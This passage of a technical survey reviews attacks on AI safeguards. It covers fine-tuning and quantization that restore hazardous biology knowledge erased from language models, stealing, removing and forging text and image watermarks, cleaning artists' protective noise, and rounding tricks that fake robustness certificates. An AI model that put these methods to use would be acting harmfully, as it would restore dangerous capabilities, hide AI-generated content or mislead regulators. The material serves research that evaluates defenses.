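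Erasure usually changes the weights only slightly, because large changes damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that three popular erasure benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model at up to 0.0003. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries a distance Δ apart, rounding removes a change of size δ smaller than Δ with probability 1 − δ/Δ. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar explanation. When enough changes disappear, the compressed erased model is nearly the same as the compressed original.

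Larger changes reduce the problem but can damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and restricted the changes to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. For one method, the compressed model's score for repeating the novels word for word fell from 75.6 to 16.4. For another, the same approach lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

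### Eleven attacks on eight methods

These studies each tried different attacks on different models, but in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the same 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, covering eight erasure methods. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six tampered with the model's activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

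The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for five of the methods. The last column is a conversation score, which reflects fluency as well as knowledge.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
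| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

Tampering restored more than 30 percentage points for every method that left the model useful. A single fine-tuning step on 64 examples restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A developer who tried only the input attacks would have thought that circuit breakers had removed nearly everything.

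Tampering tests are informative even for models whose weights stay private. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or exceeded that one too on 60 models. Developers can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might extract, including prompts they haven't thought of. All 65 models came from the same base model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

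Researchers have since adopted stronger tests. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tries several jailbreaks on each method instead of one, and scores the method by the most successful. But according to *K-Bench* (2026), a test of erasure in AI agents, methods that change the weights still rely on the model's answers to questions to show what knowledge remains.

Results also depend on the text used for retraining. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods that raise the loss on unwanted text, such as NPO, are generally better at resisting retraining on the erased subject, while methods that disturb activations, such as RMU, are better at resisting fine-tuning on other subjects. But Łucki and colleagues undid most of RMU's effect with ten examples from the retain set. That set includes neighboring subjects such as general biology, which may explain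 why the results differ.

### Recovered knowledge or newly taught knowledge

A model that answers correctly after more training may have recovered knowledge that erasure left in place, or it may have learned that knowledge again from the new data. When Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the "Who's Harry Potter" model on 8,000 sentences from the novels, its familiarity score rose almost to that of the original Llama-2. This experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the sentences contain the material that the model was supposed to have lost.

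Some attacks cannot teach the model the facts it was meant to forget. Rounding or deleting weights, for example, adds no facts about Harry Potter. Removing a direction from the activations is slightly less clear-cut, because Łucki and colleagues found the direction by comparing the erased model with the original. They also developed a version that does not need the original. When they fine-tuned the model, they used text that shared little information with the questions. In some attacks, Che and colleagues fine-tuned on 128 short extracts from biology papers, which are unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of exam questions.

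Deeb and Roger designed a test specifically to separate the two. They took a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of historical events, and erased all of them. They then fine-tuned the erased model on four fifths of the facts, T, and tested it on the remaining fifth, V. Since T says nothing about V, any improvement on V must come from knowledge still in the weights. They compared the result with the original model after the same fine-tuning:

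$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the erased model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

Deeb and Roger tested three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate was at least 88% for each method on three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training. In one experiment, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge to be kept had dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of what RMU was supposed to erase.

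The test is valid only if learning T doesn't help a model guess V, so Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. They fine-tuned a model that had never seen these birth years on T, and its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They also checked that the method can find hidden knowledge. They taught a model the birth years using one half of its layers, then trained only the other half to suppress them, which left the stored facts intact. Suppression reduced accuracy to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%.

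Researchers often test erasure on fictional facts that they have taught the model, because they can be sure the model did not know them before. When Deeb and Roger did this with the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. Facts that a model has only just learned may be easier to remove, so erasing them is weak evidence that a method can erase knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training.

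Pham and colleagues needed a similar control for images, because a search over numerical inputs might describe a concept the generator had never seen. They ran the search on film characters that were common in the training data and on others that were rare or absent. They also trained two small generators of handwritten digits, one of which never saw a particular digit. The search worked much worse for missing concepts. This supports their conclusion, but they showed the difference with sample pictures and gave no success rate for missing concepts, so it's unclear how much of the 57.9% the search could have achieved without stored knowledge.

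Deeb and Roger point out that their test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not bring back V.

The distinction matters for misuse because it affects what an attacker must already have. An attacker who has to retrain a model on detailed weapons research needs to find that research first. If a few examples of harmless text are enough to restore the erased knowledge, the erasure has hardly made misuse harder.

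### Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, included fine-tuning in their threat model from the start. They claimed that attackers could not remove their safeguard, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". Their threat model covers an attacker with the weights and a reasonable computing budget, such as 500 steps, but it does not cover jailbreaks.

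TAR applies the idea behind adversarial training to the weights. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, it simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, measures how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacker does worse. The weights θ minimize

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

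The first term is low when the model still lacks the erased knowledge after an attack. For dangerous subjects, this means its next-word predictions stay as uncertain as possible. The second term preserves the model's other abilities, and the two λs balance the terms.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried 26 fine-tuning attacks on a version of Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on the biology questions after an attack averaged 35.2% with TAR and 64.9% with RMU, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model. TAR also lowered the model's score on general knowledge outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%. It did much less to protect refusals, which fine-tuning easily removes from ordinary models. After attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with normal refusal training.

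An attacker can choose the best of the 26 attacks, so the average of 35.2% is the wrong figure for a claim about what attackers cannot do. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training. They expected later work to fix these gaps easily.

Che and colleagues' results partly support TAR. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, though none ran for more than 16 steps. But their TAR models often struggled to write fluently, and scored 0.12 for conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the usefulness of their erased models with multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without writing a sentence. They had also warned that a developer could make a model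 resist tampering by overwriting it with noise, which would make it useless. Some of TAR's resistance may come from such damage.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined this type of defense in several case studies and warned against relying on it in its current state. Che and colleagues cite that work, along with their own, as evidence that people can easily undo even defenses built to resist tampering. Qi and colleagues advise developers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models that they have tested thoroughly.

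Work from 2026 supports this caution. *TamperBench* (2026), which provides a common set of tests, reports that researchers have proposed dozens of defenses against tampering in recent years. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), such defenses assume that attackers have to teach a model harmful behavior. But pretrained models already hold much harmful knowledge, and the paper reports that attackers can bring it out without fine-tuning, by removing the refusal direction or supplying the start of a reply.

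Developers of open models may not be running such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that the leading developers thoroughly evaluate what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that they don't have to remove it from the model later. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical in 2024, because it means filtering an enormous collection of text and retraining the model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. It states how much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood, in both steps and tokens. The token count is necessary because a step can process one short example or thousands of long ones.

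Control experiments in the erasure studies also favor filtering. Zhang and colleagues trained a model without the news articles that the other models were meant to forget. Compressing it to 4 bits raised its score on questions about those articles only from 33.1 to 36.0, while the same compression raised the score of one of the erased models from 28.9 to 50.1. Pham and colleagues' search likewise found much less in the small generator trained without a particular digit.

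Filtering training data removes only what the filter catches. Pham and colleagues cite studies that found many offensive images still in LAION-400M, a large dataset for training image generators, after standard filtering. A model may also work out a missing fact from related material that the filter let through. If a user pastes in a dangerous document, or a search tool finds one, the model may be able to explain it and help apply it, even if its weights don't contain that information.

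## Watermarks and protective image noise against attackers with other aims and later tools

When an attack breaks a model or filter, the developer can retrain or update it. Watermarks and protective noise are harder to repair because they are part of texts and images the developer no longer controls, and anyone with a copy can attack them years later. Attackers may also have different aims, such as removing a watermark or adding it to something the AI never made.

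### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design. Before the model writes each token, the watermarking software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, and the model picks its next token as usual. This makes the model pick green tokens more often when many words would fit, but it rarely changes the choice when one word is almost certain to come next, as "Obama" is after "Barack".

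A detector with the key can rebuild the lists without access to the model. It counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and computes

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

This z-score is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected in text written without the key. If half the vocabulary is on the green list, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A detector that flags z-scores above 4 would flag this text only if it had at least 129 green tokens, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The watermarked passages of this length that Kirchenbauer's team generated with δ = 2 had an average of 159.5 green tokens, for a z-score of 8.4. The detector flagged 98.4% of them. Most of those it missed were highly predictable, such as text the model had memorized.

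Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that removing the watermark from a long text means changing at least about a quarter of its tokens, even for an attacker who knows the lists. But they assumed that every token starts out green. In the 200-token example only about 80% do, so the attacker has to remove about 32 green tokens to fall below the threshold. One change can remove two, because the changed token also determines the list for the next one, so an attacker who knows the lists could succeed with about 16 changes, or 8% of the text. An attacker who doesn't know them has to change tokens blindly, and each affected token still has an even chance of being green. That takes about 53 changes on average, just over a quarter of the text. A paraphrasing model can make that many changes in seconds, though they would be tedious to make by hand.

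Google's SynthID-Text instead draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities at each step and runs a knockout tournament among them. The key and the preceding tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for each candidate in every round, and the candidate with the higher value advances. The detector averages these values over the text, which gives about 0.5 for unmarked text and a higher number for marked text. In one setting, the tournament leaves the probability of any single response unchanged. Some other designs come with a proof that nobody without the key can detect the mark, but the mark may still be easy to destroy.

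Many image watermarks use two neural networks: an encoder to add a faint pattern to the finished picture and a decoder to detect it. Others, called semantic watermarks, alter the larger structure of the image.

### Removing, forging and learning the key

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's image watermark, treats removal and forgery as an attacker's main aims. Removing the watermark lets AI-generated content pass as human work. Forging it makes a developer, or a particular user, look responsible for content they had nothing to do with. Learning the watermark's key harms nobody directly, but it can make both removal and forgery easier.

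Showing that a watermark resists removal doesn't show that it resists forgery. If every picture carried the same pattern, an attacker could copy it onto a real photograph, even if the pattern survived any amount of editing. Google therefore trains its encoder to make a different mark for each picture. The two goals can also conflict. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) points out that a mark should survive a harmless paraphrase but disappear when someone maliciously changes the meaning.

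The text watermark Unigram uses one green list for every position, so changing a token does not affect the list for the next one. This makes the mark harder to remove, but it also makes the list easier to learn by counting words, which helps an attacker forge the mark. Unigram's developers considered forgery an insignificant threat.

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) tested this assumption on several green-list watermarks. Their attacker knew how the watermark worked but not the key, could only send prompts and read the responses, and had no access to the detector. The attacker compared the watermarked model's responses with an ordinary open model's responses to the same prompts. Words that followed a given context much more often in the watermarked responses were probably on the green list for that context. The queries cost less than $50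 at January 2024 prices.

The attacker could then forge the mark by having another model favor the suspected green words, or remove it by having the model avoid them while paraphrasing. Both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The main target was KGW2-SelfHash, a version that earlier work had considered safe and recommended as the most promising. On long texts, a popular paraphrasing model had removed its mark almost 0% of the time. With the learned rules, the same model succeeded more than 80% of the time, while no other method that Jovanović and colleagues tried reached 25%. The earlier removal tests had not included an attacker who first learns the rules.

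This attack relies on the watermark making some words more common. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes a later attack on a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but the attacker needs a detector that scores each sentence. The paper also describes paraphrasing models, trained to remove watermarks, that evaded every tested text watermark without querying a detector.

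A watermark that looks robust in removal tests can look weak in forgery tests. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the best of several rewriting attacks removed the SynthID-Text mark from only 14% of samples. But *DITTO* (2025), which forges marks by training a model on watermarked text, reports success against SynthID-Text. The 14% may also be too low, because *Vaporizer* counts a mark as removed only if the score falls below 0.5. If that score is the average described above, even text that never had a mark would score below 0.5 only about half the time.

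### Image marks under removal attacks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, attacked four watermarks that make small changes to pixels. To remove the watermarks, they added random noise to each picture and used a generative model to reconstruct it. The diffusion purifiers described earlier use a similar process as a defense.

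The mathematics explains why small marks are vulnerable. Let Δ be the straight-line distance between the marked and unmarked pictures, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. If a detector wrongly flags a share α of unmarked pictures, the share of marked pictures that it can catch is at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\Delta/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ equals σ and α is 1%, the limit is about 9%, even for a detector that has the key and both original pictures. Reconstruction can't raise it, because it adds no information about the mark. If Δ is five times σ, however, the limit is 99.6%, so the proof offers little against a mark that changes the picture substantially. Zhao and colleagues accordingly suggested semantic watermarks as an alternative.

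Kassis and Hengartner, who also worked on *DiffBreak*, then attacked semantic watermarks with *UnMarker* (2024). It needs no feedback from a detector and no knowledge of the watermark. It disrupts the fine detail where pixel-level marks usually sit, and makes smooth changes across groups of neighboring pixels to attack marks in the larger structure. UnMarker reduced the best detection rate for semantic watermarks to 43%. Kassis and Hengartner call this useless, which is fair for catching a determined forger of news pictures, though a platform would still catch some of the attacked images. According to *DeMark* (2026), UnMarker takes up to five minutes per image.

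In a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, many attackers tried to remove the same watermarks. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes two tracks of 300 images each. In one, the attackers knew the watermarking method but not its parameters, and in the other they knew nothing about the method. The organizers scored image quality and the share of watermarks that a detector still found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Teams could check their scores up to five times a day.

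The winners trained a network to remove a mark called StegaStamp, using pairs of pictures that differed in the mark. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), by the team that placed fifth out of 65, reports removing the marks from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. StegaStamp's original purpose was to hide links in physical photographs, so its designers had to make it survive printing and cameras rather than an attacker.

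Removal now takes less expertise because ordinary image generators can do it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested two general-purpose image models, FLUX and GPT-4o, on a semantic watermark. GPT-4o removed the mark more effectively than UnMarker when UnMarker didn't crop the image. When UnMarker cropped the image by 10%, detection fell to 18%, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. Any user might crop an image by accident, so researchers who report a removal rate should state whether the attack included cropping.

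Designers have responded with new watermarks, including one in *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) that is meant to withstand UnMarker. As with image-classifier defenses, resistance to one known attack is weak evidence that a watermark will resist later ones.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can erase any watermark without significantly reducing the quality of the output.

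The proof depends on two assumptions. First, the attacker can judge whether a text or image is still a good response to the prompt. Second, the attacker can make random changes that preserve quality often enough, and over many steps these changes can turn one good response into almost any other.

The attacker starts with the watermarked response, makes a random change, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, and repeats. After enough steps, the result depends very little on where it started, much as the order of a well-shuffled deck depends very little on the original order. It is then close to a random good response chosen without the key. A useful detector must seldom flag such responses, because otherwise it would keep accusing people who never used the model. After t steps,

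$$P(\text{detected}) \le \alpha + d_t$$

where α is the detector's false-positive rate and d_t measures how far the attacker's result still is from a random good response. If α is 1% and d_t has fallen to 2%, the detector catches the attacker at most 3% of the time. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector. Zhang and colleagues used this attack to remove three text watermarks and several image watermarks, with only minor loss of quality.

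Defenders can question either assumption. Someone who asks a model for a technical report because they lack the expertise to write it may not notice when a change introduces an error. A watermark that takes a thousand careful changes to remove may also still deter most people. Zhang's team expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since an attacker can have one model propose the changes and another judge them.

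Other defenders accept the theorem and make a weaker claim. Gowal and colleagues write that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. *VOW* (2026) proposes a way to check text for a mark without revealing it to the checker. It tested its watermark against paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 Turbo, as earlier work had done, and then by the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, and it limits its claim to relatively intact text. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes audits that set separate limits on two errors: attributing a text to a model that did not write it, and failing to attribute a text to the model that did. These limits apply to a stated set of edits, so an audit could show that a provider has exceeded them.

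Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) concedes that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is a reasonable point about authorship, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants to know whether a student did the work, because a rewritten essay can keep the model's argument, structure and evidence.

### Deployed marks and what their makers claim

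In August 2026, the EU AI Act began requiring providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. That month, Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models, using a version of SynthID-Text. Google had been watermarking images since 2023 and Gemini's text since 2024.

According to Gowal and colleagues, SynthID-Image has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. They tested a variant offered to partner companies against 30 everyday changes, such as rotation, compression and added text, and reported that it was more robust than other published methods. Against deliberate attackers, their main aim is to make black-box attacks "computationally infeasible at scale". Refuting that claim would require a figure for how much computation such attacks need.

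Outside tests suggest that the mark can be removed from individual images. University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker worked more than half the time on different AI models, including those with SynthID. *MarkNull* (2026) tried several attacks on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 and used Gemini to check for the mark. One attack left the mark intact, but the more advanced ones caused what the paper calls a "catastrophic failure". Twenty images can show that removal is possible but are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Even if an attack worked on all 20, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

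Google increased its reliance on its invisible watermark, SynthID, in August 2026. Users can now remove the visible label, but SynthID stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

Anthropic claims only that light editing "probably won't" remove its text watermark, and says that replacing every word will. Most real edits fall between the two. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that heavily edited, paraphrased or translated text may not carry a detectable mark, and that very short passages may not give a reliable signal. For six older models, the mark may also be unreliable when a developer changes certain sampling settings.

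Even without an attack, detection can be weak. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. It did little better than chance on computer code, because code leaves few free choices of token and the samples were short. A deployed detector may do better, since this test used a simple average and Google has also released a trained detector. A test of watermark removal has to start with texts in which the detector finds the mark, because otherwise texts it already missed will be counted as successful removals.

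When Anthropic announced its watermark, nobody outside the company could check its robustness claim because the detector was not available. Outsiders could not check critics' claims either. Nemecek and colleagues describe a tool whose maker said it would remove Claude's watermark. More than ten thousand people endorsed the tool on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Anthropic has since opened the detector to selected organizations, including independent researchers.

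It is hard to tell whether a model's text carries a watermark without the detector. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In the test, the model is told to copy a sentence and end it with one of four words, and the tester checks whether the preceding words consistently shift the choice. The test found no consistent shift in any of ten configurations.

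Experiments on a small open model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text does not mark a word when the few tokens before it have already appeared earlier in the text. If the software counts the user's prompt as earlier text, copying a sentence from the prompt turns off the mark in the copied text, where the test looks for it, but not in the rest of the output.

A redesigned test found a consistent shift on Fable, but none on two other Claude models that were not yet marked. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and its refusals depended on the numbers in the prompt. This violated a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the planned verdict was "inconclusive". By November, Anthropic listed the other two models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as marked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5 now showed a shift much like Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 still showed almost none. The evidence favors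 a watermark as the cause, but the first ten results would have misled anyone who took them as proof that there was no watermark.

Google and Anthropic can improve their detectors at any time, but they cannot change the marks on text and images that people already have. Gowal and colleagues therefore consider it more important to address threats in the encoder. They also note that new versions may inherit old weaknesses.

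### Noise that protects pictures

The owner of a picture adds protective noise to mislead a model, and the attacker is whoever wants the model to work anyway. Fawkes, which a group at the University of Chicago released in 2020, alters photographs of a person's face so that a facial-recognition system trained on them fails to recognize that person in other pictures. The same group released Glaze in 2023 to stop people from training an image generator to imitate an artist's style. The group's Nightshade is more aggressive. It aims to make a generator trained on enough Nightshade images learn wrong associations, such as matching a prompt word to the wrong kind of picture.

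An image's owner has only one chance to add protective noise, while an attacker can download the protection tool, study it, and wait for better models. The owner also has no decoder to update later, as they would with a watermark.

In 2021 a team led by Evani Radiya-Dixit made this argument about Fawkes and a similar tool, and tested two kinds of attacker. One used the public tool to protect other photographs and trained a recognition system on them, so that it learned to ignore the noise. The other knew nothing about the tool and waited for a newer recognition system. Both strategies could defeat the protection. The second is a particular problem for the defender, because testing against every system available at release cannot rule it out.

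Protections can also fail against tools that already exist. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), by Robert Hönig and colleagues, tested Glaze, Mist and another protection by imitating the styles of ten artists. The most successful methods used only techniques available before the protections came out. One of these, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then runs it through a model that enlarges and sharpens images. Hönig's team concluded that the protections were "broken from day one". New versions of Glaze and Mist came out after the team had finished its study with human judges, but in further tests these did not stop the imitation either.

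*Glaze* (2023) had acknowledged some of this risk. It lists being "future-proof" as an inherent challenge and warns that people can still imitate artists from older, unprotected works. It reports that Glaze withstood one other imitation method and simple pixel smoothing, but neither is as strong as rebuilding the picture with a generative model.

Glaze's makers have also disputed attacks. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), they reran an earlier removal method with its developers' code. They argued that it had little effect except for famous historical painters, whose work the image generator had already learned from its training data. The objection is sound. A generator that can already imitate Monet doesn't need to learn anything from a protected Monet, so tests of attacks need controls as much as tests of defenses do.

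After the noisy-upscaling attack, the Glaze team released version 2.1 and said it was more resistant to attacks that add noise or discard information. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a removal model on pictures protected with that version and reported promising results. Even if version 2.1 had withstood such attacks, it would have protected only pictures that artists had not yet published or could replace everywhere. A claim about such a tool therefore needs a version number and a date.

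*Nightshade* (2023) argues that if companies learn to detect its images and leave them out of training, the tool will have worked as a "do-not-train" filter. That is a success for an artist who only wants to stay out of the training data, so a high detection rate alone does not refute the claim.

LightShed, a later tool, weakens this argument because it can also clean the images. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed estimates the noise that Glaze, Nightshade or both added to a picture and subtracts it. A company with such a tool could train on the cleaned picture instead of discarding it. Nightshade's makers can still reply that cleaning has to work cheaply on millions or billions of pictures, so their remaining claim is about cost.

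## What proofs and certificates leave uncovered

A certificate holds against every attack within its stated limits, but an attacker who steps outside its assumptions can succeed without contradicting it.

### How a certificate for an image works

Randomized smoothing is a way to certify large image classifiers. It builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To label an image, g makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value in each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best guarantee possible without knowing more about f.

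Suppose f labels a noisy copy A with probability at least p_A, and gives any other label with probability at most p_B. An attacker who moves the image a straight-line distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so the probabilities can change only so much. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the move. The probability of A then falls to

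$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By the same argument, the probability of another label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The label stays A as long as the first number is larger than the second. This is true for every d smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

For example, let σ be 0.5, p_A 80% and p_B 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.12, or 0.53, and no change smaller than 0.53 can alter g's label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this size could shift one value by 135 of 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 4 levels each.

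Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower limit, so the method had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified the correct label for 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3.

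The guarantee also does not ensure that g will answer. In practice, g declines to label an image when the vote among the noisy copies is close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can make the vote close with a change slightly smaller than R, and so force g to decline often.

Other certificates rely on a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as the image changes, rather than on random samples. Given that limit, the top label's lead over the others determines a distance within which no attack can change the label. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to two billion weights. Its best model certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a distance of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier model of this type. It labeled only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly, so the guarantee still requires giving up a lot of accuracy.

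### Changes that the certificate does not cover

Straight-line distance is a poor measure of what people notice. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made smooth changes to images. The changes were large in straight-line distance, but the images still looked natural. Their attack searched for images that the classifier would both mislabel and certify. It succeeded because a certificate depends only on whether nearby images get the same label, and an image can be surrounded by others with the same wrong label.

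On CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.5, the attacked images had an average certified distance of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On ImageNet with σ at 1, however, the average was lower for attacked images (0.64) than for natural ones (1.04). Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a method that certifies robustness to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. For its larger models, about 33% of attacked images were mislabeled and certified, while 29% of natural images were correctly labeled and certified.

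Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that these certificates are technically correct. The certificates guarantee that small further changes to an image will not alter its label, but not that the label is right or that the image has not already been altered. A developer can therefore use them to measure robustness on a test set of unaltered images with known labels, but not to decide whether to trust an image from an unknown source.

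Certificates can even help an attacker, because they show which changes to an image are too small to fool the model and so not worth trying. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this information and found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks.

### Rounding errors

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to this number and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

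Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors against a verifier that was supposed to determine whether any permitted change to an image could fool a network. They took 64 images that had passed and adjusted the brightness of each until it only just passed. They then looked for altered images that rounding errors would push over the boundary. They ran the networks with five implementations, which made 320 cases, and found images that contradicted the verifier in 82 of them. Any one of these is enough to refute the verifier's guarantee, but the share is a poor guide to how often it fails on ordinary images, because the researchers chose borderline cases on purpose.

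Rounding can make a certified distance slightly too large. The attack in Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein's *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) searched for fooling images in that gap. It did not need specially adjusted images, and it succeeded on up to 15% of images for a network trained on MNIST. This figure relies on ordinary software, which also rounds, to measure whether a change is within the certified distance. Under a stricter measurement, the success rates were lower but still above zero. Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower limit for every result. Subtracting a small safety margin from each certificate is not a reliable fix, because the size of the error depends on the data and the model.

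Randomized smoothing has the same weakness. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that detects the traces of rounding left when a computer adds noise to a particular number. Smoothing certified that the label would not change within a distance of 1.26 of one point, but a point about 0.8 away had a different label. They warn that a company could use this trick to fake certificates for a regulator. Their corrected procedure adds almost no computing time for images. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the original procedure, so the flaw matters most when the classifier's builder has a reason to cheat.

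A dishonest supplier can also hide behavior that appears only on certain hardware or software. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks, because the verifiers analyzed the ideal network and not the one that would run. A certificate should therefore specify the hardware and software it covers.

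### A proof about linear readers

LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, erases a concept, such as grammatical gender, from a model's activations. For a concept with two values, it makes the average activation the same for both values while changing the activations as little as possible. The method comes with a proof about a limited class of attackers.

A linear reader tries to recover the concept z from a weighted sum of the activations x. Let μ be the shared average after erasure, and let ℓ be a convex loss, such as the one that researchers normally use to train probes. For any weights w and constant b,

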